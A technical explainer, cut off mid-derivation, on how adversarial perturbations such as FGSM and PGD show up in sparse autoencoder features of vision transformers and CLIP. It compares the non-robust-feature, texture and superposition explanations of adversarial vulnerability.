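# How adversarial images appear in the sparse dictionary features of vision and CLIP models

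## What is an adversarial image, and what does a sparse dictionary show inside a vision model?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately made small changes to so that a vision model misidentifies it but a person does not. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard example. The image classifier GoogLeNet changed its classification of a panda photograph from "panda" to "gibbon" after the researchers added a pattern too faint to see.

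A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to see what such a pattern does inside a model. It is a small network that rewrites the numbers in one layer of the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People can often name what a single direction, or feature, represents, such as "hen" or "blue feathers". When an attack makes a model misclassify a panda as a gibbon, the SAE can help show whether the attack activated the features that real gibbons activate, slightly changed many unrelated features or those that respond to surface texture, or did some mixture of these.

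### Attacks within a budget

A model with parameters $\theta$ takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values, and assigns a probability to its correct label $y$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is high when that probability is low. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise it.

The attacker needs a limit, since otherwise he could simply swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the limit as a set of allowed perturbations, chosen to capture what looks similar to a person. The usual set is the $\ell_\infty$ ball, in which no pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$:

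$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

This $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. For the panda it was .007, which on GoogLeNet's number scale matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The budget is only a proxy for how people perceive the change. Goodfellow and colleagues also used $\varepsilon = .25$ on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, which is a large change, but people can still read the digits.

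An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, so it raises the loss for the correct label $y$. A targeted attack aims for one wrong label $t$, chosen in advance, so it lowers the loss for $t$. Since an untargeted attack has no target class, one can only look at whichever class the model predicts afterward.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the panda paper, does the whole job in one step. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every pixel value by the full budget. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, sets out both versions:

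$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)) \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$
$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)) \quad \text{(targeted)}$$

A last step clips the result to valid pixel values, as another review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), notes.

The reason for using the sign is easiest to see in a linear model, whose score is a dot product $w^\top x$. Within the budget, the perturbation $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ raises the score most. The increase is $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a budget of .007 shifts the score by more than a thousand times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero, because its positive and negative effects on the score cancel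 on average.

Deep networks are not linear, so a single step is an approximation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) repeats the later finding that FGSM understates how vulnerable a model is in the worst case. Even so, on the digits at $\varepsilon = .25$, Goodfellow and colleagues got a maxout network (a type of neural network) to misclassify 89.4% of attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

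Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(s)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(s)}, y))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to within the perturbation budget after each step. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, it clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Attackers often run the attack several times, each from a different random point inside the ball. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD has become the standard benchmark attack.

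Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images of digits and small objects. The runs ended at nearly the same loss, but the final perturbations lay at angles close to 90° from one another. So an image has many adversarial versions that are about equally damaging, even though their perturbations have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel. This result doesn't show whether the versions also differ inside the model. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated, more damaging perturbations could exist.

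Other attacks are easy to see. An attacker can put a garish printed patch next to an object, or label an object with the name of something else. These attacks change a small region by any amount, while FGSM and PGD change the whole image very slightly. A person still understands the scene correctly despite the addition. A written word also has a meaning, which a model may have learned to recognise. Results on visible attacks, including defences against written words, therefore need a separate test before anyone applies them to faint perturbations.

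### From patches to captions

Most of the SAE work on vision uses vision transformers, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The model cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of numbers and maps that list linearly to a vector of fixed width, called a patch token. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ with patches of side $P$ yields $HW/P^2$ patch tokens. The model adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and puts one extra learned vector, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence.

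A 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patch tokens, plus one CLS token. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. The Base size has twelve layers and uses 768 numbers for each token. Every layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to the token's current numbers, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The final state of the CLS token represents the whole image. Attention spans the whole image from the first layer, so a change in one corner can affect any token.

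CLIP pairs an image encoder, often a vision transformer, with a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images paired with text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training batch held 32,768 pairs, and the two encoders learned to give matching images and texts similar vectors and mismatched ones dissimilar vectors. Similarity is measured by the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

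To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a koala", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector lies closest to the image vector. This is zero-shot classification, since the model needs no training examples from the task. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million examples that network had trained on. With $I(x)$ for the image vector and $T(c)$ for the vector of class $c$'s caption, the probability of a class is

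$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s \cos(I(x), T(c)))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s \cos(I(x), T(c')))}$$

where $s$ is a learned scale that the team capped at 100. At that cap, a gain of 0.02 in cosine multiplies the odds of one caption over another by about seven, so a small turn of the image vector can be enough to change the answer. A targeted attack on CLIP holds the caption vectors fixed and pushes the image vector towards one of them. The "target class" is then whatever the attacker's caption describes, and the other captions on the list help decide how far the image vector has to move.

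### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE works on the activation vector $a$ of one token at one layer, with $d$ numbers in it. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the most common form:

$$f(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$
$$\hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f(a) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

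The first line is the encoder, which produces a code $f(a)$ with far more entries than $a$ and uses ReLU to set the negative ones to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the matching entry of the code gives the amount of that direction to add. A dictionary feature is an entry and its direction. The code is longer than the activation vector because layers seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, an idea known as superposition.

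The training loss trades accurate reconstruction against a sparse code:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(a)\|_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes more entries to zero. An input's L0 is the number of entries above zero. A ReLU SAE does not fix this number, so an unusual input can activate many more dictionary features than an ordinary one.

A TopK SAE replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. An attack can then swap dictionary features or change their strengths, but it cannot raise L0 above $k$, so a flat L0 isn't informative about the attack. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so a single image can use somewhat more or fewer than $k$ features. Matryoshka SAEs instead change the reconstruction task, requiring the SAE to rebuild the activation from a small first group of dictionary features alone,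 then from successively larger groups that each contain the previous one, up to the full dictionary.

The reconstruction is never perfect. When Stevens and colleagues edit the code, they add back the leftover $a - \hat a$ so that the edit is the only change to the activation. The leftover complicates the study of adversarial images, because part of an attack's effect may be in it and not in any dictionary feature.

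### What dictionary features respond to

The training loss contains no labels, so researchers name the dictionary features after training. They run a large set of images through the model, rank the images by how strongly each activates a given dictionary feature, and look for what the top images have in common. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, do this with PatchSAE, a ReLU SAE with 49,152 dictionary features that they trained on all tokens of a CLIP model. Because PatchSAE runs on every patch token, it can also show where in the picture a dictionary feature fires. In two pictures of hens in different settings, one dictionary feature fired on the hen in both, while others, for "yellow" and "net", each fired in only one. Other dictionary features respond to a dog's nose and to the printed word MILK. The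 MILK feature suggests how a written-word attack could affect the model, because such an attack puts an actual word in the picture.

Lim and colleagues also compute a label entropy for each dictionary feature. They add up the feature's activation within each ImageNet class, convert the sums to shares $p_c$, and take $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. An entropy of zero means all the top images belong to one class. Among the features they could interpret, those with low entropy tended to correspond to a specific class and those with higher entropy to a shared style. Many features that fired rarely, weakly and across many classes had no meaning they could recognise.

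Stevens and colleagues trained their SAEs on CLIP and on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without captions. Their CLIP dictionary has a "crash" feature that fires on wrecked cars, crashed planes and cartoon collisions. Its "Brazil" feature fires on Rio de Janeiro, the national flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The DINOv2 dictionary has features for sand, toilets and cars. Texture and object features can overlap. Sand is a surface and a toilet is an object, but "blue feathers" is a colour and a texture that together help identify the bird.

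Names given this way can be wrong. When the team looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2, they found one that fired on their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. A name also describes what a feature responds to when it is most active, but an attack may raise its activation only a little, in a range that nobody has inspected.

A better check is to change the dictionary feature and watch the output. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed "blue feathers" on a picture of a blue jay, a bird classifier built on CLIP switched its prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. The result is persuasive for that bird, but they show only examples and don't report a success rate over a large sample.

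*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for how consistently a unit responds to one concept. The score averages the similarity between pairs of images, as judged by a separate vision model, and gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. The highest-scoring units responded to subjects such as hockey or close-ups of koalas. In a study with 71 people and 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement rose to 93.5% when the two scores being compared were far apart and fell to 55.7%, barely above chance, when they were close. The best of CLIP's original units scored 0.01 at each layer tested, against 1.00 for the best entries in the widest dictionaries. Because these figures compare only the best units, they are little evidence about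 a typical dictionary feature, and an attack can also use features that score poorly.

### Public dictionaries

The teams behind all three papers have released code, so anyone can repeat much of this work. *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit from Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), has the largest public set of ready-made SAEs for the purpose. The set covers every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches, and of a DINO model of the same size. For CLIP there are ReLU SAEs for all tokens, for the CLS token alone and for patch tokens alone, plus TopK versions with $k = 64$ for CLS tokens and $k = 64$ or 128 for patch tokens. Each dictionary has 49,152 entries. The team trained them on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they may have no entry for a direction that only attacks use.

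The L0 of these SAEs on normal images varies a great deal:

| Layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 | ReLU, all tokens: mean L0 | ReLU, CLS only: mean L0 | ReLU, CLS only: share of dictionary in use | TopK, CLS only: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,110.9 | 934.8 | 4.3% | 64 |
| 2 | 717.8 | 711.8 | 2.5% | 64 |
| 5 | 1,953.8 | 506.8 | 16.8% | 64 |
| 8 | 1,570.8 | 623.0 | 82.1% | 64 |
| 11 | 1,405.0 | 386.1 | 99.996% | 64 |

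Joseph and colleagues note that these counts are far higher than those for language models. In the small model GPT-2, for example, 12 to 74 active entries per token is normal. They suggest several possible reasons, including that training methods borrowed from language may not suit images, but they don't identify the cause. They also report that some dictionary features in their TopK SAEs still mix several concepts.

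Some of these codes are not very sparse. At layer 2, only about 1,250 entries of the CLS-only ReLU dictionary ever fire, and an average image activates more than half of them. A count of active dictionary features on an attacked image therefore means little without the count for clean images from the same SAE, layer and kind of token.

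## What do the rival explanations of adversarial images predict?

Small perturbations fool nearly every image classifier, and researchers have three main explanations. Attacks may add real patterns that predict the target class but are invisible to people. They may exploit a model's reliance on texture and fine detail. Or they may exploit the way a layer represents many concepts in few dimensions. When an attack changes a model's label from "panda" to "gibbon", each explanation implies different changes in the dictionary features.

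### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, visible or not. Their definitions assume a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the dataset. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

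$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images but fails to do so under attack. Suppose a feature $f$ averages 0.5 on one class and −0.5 on the other, and an attack within the budget can shift it by 0.8. The attack can then reduce the correlation from 0.5 to −0.3, which makes the feature evidence for the wrong class. Ordinary training does not penalize the use of such a feature, because the loss on clean images depends only on how well the feature predicts the label.

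To find out whether real datasets contain non-robust features, the team ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. Choose a target label for each training image, and attack the image until the classifier predicts that label.
3. Relabel the attacked image with the target. A person now sees a picture of a dog with the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone.
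5. Test the new classifier on clean images with their correct labels.

The team chose the targets at random in one version. In the other, they used a fixed rule that labelled every dog "cat". The fixed rule makes the visible content misleading, because a classifier that learned from it would call clean dogs cats. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, neither version should teach a classifier to recognise real cats.

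| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, so guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The new classifiers did far better, which means the perturbations carried information about what real members of the target class look like.

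The fixed-rule figures are more convincing, even though they are lower. With random targets, the visible content is uncorrelated with the new labels, so a classifier could learn from robust features that the attack has shifted only slightly towards the target. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to robust features in the random-target data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the fixed rule controls for this. Under that rule, the robust features still indicate the old class, and a small perturbation can't reverse that.

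Ilyas and colleagues also used the fixed-rule images to explain why an attack on one model often fools another. They trained five architectures on images made by attacking a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images. Two models trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features should affect both.

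### Attacks that teach a new model nothing

Some adversarial images carry no such information. To make them, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained ten extra classifiers on the same data as the one he was attacking. Each step of his attack lowered the attacked classifier's loss on the target label and the other ten classifiers' loss on the correct label, so the perturbation had to exploit something peculiar to the attacked classifier.

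On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD reached its target class on 99.6% of images, and 52.1% of the attacks transferred to a freshly trained model. Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images on the model it was built against, but only 0.8% of its attacks transferred. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, shifting each class label to the next. A classifier trained on the PGD images classified 23.7% of clean test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for one trained on his images. The classifier trained on his images gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned from the visible content and largely ignored the perturbations.

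Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, contains no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.9 on this task. He trained a ResNet18 until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and a perturbation of 0.01 then fooled it on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, which makes it a fault in the model rather than a pattern in the data.

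Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had never meant that every adversarial image comes from a useful feature, only that enough of them do that better, bug-free training would not remove the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's attacks do not transfer to other models, as their explanation of transfer predicts, and that a model trained on these images does not learn to classify ordinary ones. By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Standard PGD finds perturbations that generalise, but an attacker can also find ones that do not by searching for them.

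The exchange suggests a test for a dictionary. If PGD works by adding patterns that real gibbons share, it should raise the target-class features for "gibbon", and Nakkiran's attack should raise them less, at least in the earlier layers. Near the output, any successful attack has to produce activations that the model classifies as a gibbon. If both attacks raised the target-class features equally throughout the network, we could infer little from the increase about whether the perturbation contained a pattern from the data.

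### Do the patterns survive a change of training objective?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ask for more than Ilyas and colleagues did. They call a feature truly useful only if models can learn from it under several training objectives. They therefore built one set of images restricted to robust features and another restricted to non-robust ones, both extracted from supervised classifiers. On each set they trained four kinds of model:

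- a classifier that learns from labels;
- a contrastive model, which learns to match altered copies of the same image;
- a masked model, which fills in missing patches;
- a diffusion model, which removes noise.

For the last three, they added a linear classifier on top. They divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with natural images and took the lowest of the four ratios as the score.

On CIFAR-10, the robust images scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. In the original experiments, which used only supervised training, the scores were almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. The gap is also wide on Tiny ImageNet, but the published numbers are inconsistent, because the non-robust images have a ratio of 0.074 under contrastive learning while the reported minimum is 0.134.

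Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training objective. The relabelling experiment remains valid, since Ilyas and colleagues defined and measured usefulness by the label. The newer result does limit how far the patterns carry over, because adversarial images transferred easily between different supervised architectures but poorly between models with different objectives, even when the architecture was the same.

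This matters for CLIP, which was trained with a contrastive method and not on class labels. Li and colleagues' contrastive model, SimCLR, was trained only on images, so their result may not hold for training on captions. Still, it is a good reason to compute an attack on the CLIP model that the dictionary describes, because an attack computed on an ImageNet classifier might use patterns that CLIP never learned.

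The other half of the original argument looks weaker after tests by Li and colleagues. Ilyas and colleagues had generated images to match the activations of a robust model, and found that ordinary training on them gave a fairly robust classifier. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks than PGD. Under it, a supervised classifier trained on such images kept 18.9% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, and a contrastive one kept 0.23% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Choosing the right data does not seem to be enough to make a model robust. Engstrom and colleagues had already said that they did not regard the dataset as the only cause.

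### Texture and fine detail

Perturbations usually look like static, which suggests that they may act on texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and that increasing their bias towards shape improves accuracy and robustness. If a model recognises a gibbon mainly by its fur, an attacker may not need to add anything shaped like a gibbon. A preference for texture on ordinary photographs makes such an attack possible, but it doesn't show that attacks actually work this way.

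The idea can be stated more precisely in terms of frequency. A discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness or colour, and the high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. In another reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that models can learn to classify images from the high-frequency part alone. Engstrom and colleagues saw this as another example of a useful pattern that means nothing to people. On their view, fine detail is one kind of non-robust feature, so the texture account is a special case of the non-robust feature account.

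The main evidence against a purely high-frequency account comes from attacks that avoid high frequencies. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that random noise fools models far more often when it contains only low frequencies. It also suggests that convolutional networks respond especially to low-frequency patterns when they identify a class, which is almost the opposite of the texture account.

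*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared attacks restricted to different frequencies with an unrestricted one. Against models with defences, the low-frequency attack was much more effective than the unrestricted attack. On NasNet, an undefended network, when the attacker could use the network's gradients, the low-frequency attack beat the other restricted attacks but did worse than the unrestricted one. So an attack can succeed without fine detail, but against an ordinary model it does better when it can use the whole spectrum. The success against defended models may also be due mostly to the defences, since the researchers' explanation is that adversarial training had left the low frequencies poorly protected.

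Anyone who repeats this comparison with a dictionary needs to check that the perturbation contains only the chosen frequencies. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a version of PGD with this restriction. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the sign operation in each step turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content, so the final perturbation includes frequencies outside the chosen set. The $\ell_2$ version stays within the set.

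The texture account implies that texture features should activate more strongly than object features, and that target-class features should activate mainly when surface texture helps identify the class. However, pixel frequency is only a rough guide to what a dictionary feature represents. Broad stripes are a low-frequency texture, and a pattern of tiny pixel changes may activate a feature for whole animals after several layers. Texture features might also respond to any added static, whether or not it fools the model. A low-frequency attack of the same size is a useful comparison because it can change the model's answer without adding much static.

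### Too many concepts for the space

The superposition account looks for the weakness in the model's geometry. Suppose that a layer represents concept $i$ by a direction $v_i$ of length one, and that the activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activity $a_i$. A later layer can read concept $j$ by projecting the vector onto $v_j$. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

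$$v_j^\top h = v_j^\top \sum_i a_i v_i = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the concept's own activity. The sum is interference, which would be zero if all the directions were at right angles. A layer with $d$ dimensions can have at most $d$ such directions, so if a model represents more than $d$ concepts, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images because most of the $a_i$ are zero.

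An attacker can make the small terms add up. Suppose the "gibbon" direction has no activity on a panda photograph, and 50 unrelated directions each overlap with it by either 0.1 or -0.1. The attacker changes the activity of each unrelated direction by 0.05, choosing the sign to match the overlap. Each change adds 0.005 to the "gibbon" reading, and together they add 0.25. Also changing "gibbon" directly by 0.05 raises the reading to 0.30, six times the effect of the direct change alone. If the signs were random, the 50 contributions would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.035.

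Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a model can learn negative biases to suppress interference on ordinary inputs. A bias of −0.1 would suppress the random total of 0.035, but not a reading of 0.30. They add that errors can build up across layers, since false activity in one layer becomes input to the next.

The size of the effect depends on how the attacker is limited. In the example, every concept could move by 0.05. If an $\ell_2$ limit applies to all the changes together instead, the best attack moves the reading only $\sqrt{1 + 50 \times 0.1^2} \approx 1.22$ times as far as it could without overlap. Moving it three times as far would take 800 overlaps of that size. A real attacker also controls the pixels, not the activities directly, so some combinations of changes may be impossible to produce.

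### Evidence from toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea in a network small enough to measure the overlaps exactly. The network compresses its input features into a smaller number of hidden values, then tries to rebuild them. Without superposition, the weights that rebuild the first feature are $(1, 0, 0, 0, \ldots)$. With superposition, they look more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \ldots)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small overlap, not a perturbation budget. Each extra nonzero weight lets an attacker alter the rebuilt first feature by changing another input.

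The team controlled superposition by varying sparsity, the fraction of the time that a feature is zero. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other, so the network can represent more of them. The attacks were 10% of the size of the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The team was hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real models comes from superposition, and noted that other compelling theories don't involve it.

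Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 hidden units and 30 levels of sparsity. With the original attack, which Elhage and colleagues had derived by hand, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. With a more standard gradient attack, vulnerability also rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. (Their printed formula for features per dimension divides by the number of features. Elhage and colleagues divide by the number of hidden dimensions, which is what the name implies.)

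Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so this comparison doesn't isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore also tested the reverse, training networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs while holding the sparsity fixed. Both vulnerability and superposition fell. In an ordinary network, attacked inputs activated many overlapping features at once, whereas in a robust one both clean and attacked inputs activated few. The robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions probably matters as well as their number. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that adversarial training in the same kind of toy model discards exactly the features planted as non-robust, although "non-robust" there only means low in amplitude.

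Stevinson and colleagues moved from reconstruction to classification. In their synthetic task each input value is evidence for one class, and the network must pass all the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. To move the answer from class $j$ to class $k$, the best $\ell_2$ perturbation is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ maps the input into the narrow layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions that read out the two classes. The formula changes evidence for unrelated classes too, according to how their directions overlap with $w_k - w_j$. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, against zero for random ones. The basic network in this test is linear, so PGD had little else to find, and the agreement confirms the algebra more than it supports a claim about deep networks.

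Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training sometimes increases the effective number of features while improving robustness, which suggests that reducing superposition isn't the only way to make a model robust.

Gorton and Lewis think that superposition could explain the relabelling experiment too. They see a perturbation as a mixture of normally useful signals, so a new model trained on the mixture learns about clean images. They think perturbations look like static because an attack pushes on many unrelated features at once. Transfer between models is also compatible with both accounts. In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the models' geometries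 became more alike, and models trained on similar data tend to develop similar geometries. The two accounts can therefore both be true of the same attack.

### The predictions side by side

Unlike its rivals, the superposition explanation predicts that many unrelated dictionary features will change slightly, in directions that add up to evidence for the target. A ReLU SAE could then show a higher L0, as Gorton and Lewis report for ResNet18.

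The target-class feature is harder to predict. An SAE that separated the concepts perfectly would show the 50 small changes from the example and no gibbon, even though the next layer responded as if a gibbon were present. But an SAE's encoder also projects the activation vector onto directions and applies a threshold, so the interference that affects the model can also make the SAE's "gibbon" feature fire when the pixels contain no gibbon pattern.

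| | Non-robust features | Texture and high frequencies | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-class features | Rise, because the attack adds patterns that predict the target | Rise mainly where a surface helps to identify the class | May rise through interference |
| Unrelated dictionary features | Little change beyond what random noise causes | Little change, unless they respond to texture | Many small changes that add up |
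| Texture features | Rise if they help to predict the target | Rise more than object features | No special role |
| An attack limited to low frequencies | Works if broad patterns also predict the target | Works poorly | Works if broad changes reach overlapping directions |

The first column assumes that the SAE has captured the relevant patterns in its target-class features, which it may not have. A non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, is any function from pixels to a number, while a dictionary feature is a direction that helps to rebuild one layer's activations, so the two kinds of feature need not match one to one.

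One non-robust feature may be spread over many dictionary features. For example, 100 dictionary features might each correlate with the label at only 0.1 and be independent of each other given the label. Each would look almost useless alone, and a researcher would probably not name any of them after the class, but their sum correlates with the label at about 0.71. If an attack can shift each feature by 0.2 standard deviations against the label, each correlation changes from 0.1 to −0.1, and the sum's changes to −0.71. The sum is then a strongly predictive non-robust feature that no single dictionary feature represents. The attack would appear in the dictionary as diffuse activation, which is also the pattern expected from superposition.

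Nakkiran objects to the original definition of a non-robust feature because every robust feature has a non-robust twin that takes the same values on all the real data. An SAE trained only on ordinary photographs has no examples on which the twins differ, so nothing in its training favors giving them separate entries. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructed a related case by combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues answered that such mixtures can't account for the fixed-rule experiment, since a new classifier would have attached the robust part to the wrong label and failed on clean images. Their argument supports the existence of non-robust features that are predictive on their own, but they don't address how a model's layers represent them.

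Finally, a dictionary feature with a clear name can itself be non-robust. The "gibbon" entry, together with the layers below it, computes a number from the pixels, so one can scale its activation, use it as $f$ and calculate its correlation with the label before and after the worst perturbation. The entry is non-robust if it identifies gibbons well on clean photographs but faint perturbations can reverse that correlation.

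## How can one tell which features an attack has used?

To tell which features an attack has used, a researcher splits the attack's effect on a layer into one part per dictionary feature, then estimates how far each part moves the model towards the wrong class. Knowing which features changed is not enough to explain the wrong answer, because a feature can change a great deal without affecting the choice between "panda" and "gibbon", while hundreds of changes too small to notice can add up and decide it.

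### Splitting the attack's effect

Write $h$ for the activation vector at one layer, $d_i$ for the direction of dictionary feature $i$, and $a_i$ for its activation. The SAE gives $h = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + e$, where $b$ is a fixed bias and $e$ is the leftover that it fails to rebuild. Subtracting the clean image's equation from the attacked image's removes the bias:

$$\Delta h = \sum_i \Delta a_i\, d_i + \Delta e$$

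The equation is exact only because it includes the leftover, which can be important. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leftovers of its language-model SAEs accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance, and that removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A faint perturbation may change $h$ only slightly, so a leftover that is small compared with $h$ can still be large compared with $\Delta h$.

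With a TopK SAE, the $\Delta a_i$ can also exaggerate the attack's effect. A dictionary feature just below the cutoff has an activation of zero, and a tiny increase in its input can raise it to roughly the cutoff value. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this in language models by switching off one dictionary feature and observing the next layer's SAE. The set of active features changed in 74% to 89% of cases across five pairs of public SAEs. When it did, the features that entered or left the set accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared size of the change, on average. In a ReLU SAE, the features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%.

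Li also found that these jumps, once decoded, add up to a larger change than the actual change in the model, so $\Delta e$ cancels part of the sum in the equation above. The jumps follow from the TopK rule, so they should occur in vision models too. Anyone using a TopK SAE on adversarial images should therefore record the encoder's scores before the cutoff as well as the final activations.

### From a change to the wrong answer

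Suppose the model reads its answer directly from $h$, with a vector $w_s$ for the source class ("panda") and $w_t$ for the target class ("gibbon"). The margin is the target's score minus the source's, and the attack changes it by

$$\Delta m = \sum_i c_i + (w_t - w_s)^\top \Delta e, \qquad c_i = \Delta a_i\,(w_t - w_s)^\top d_i$$

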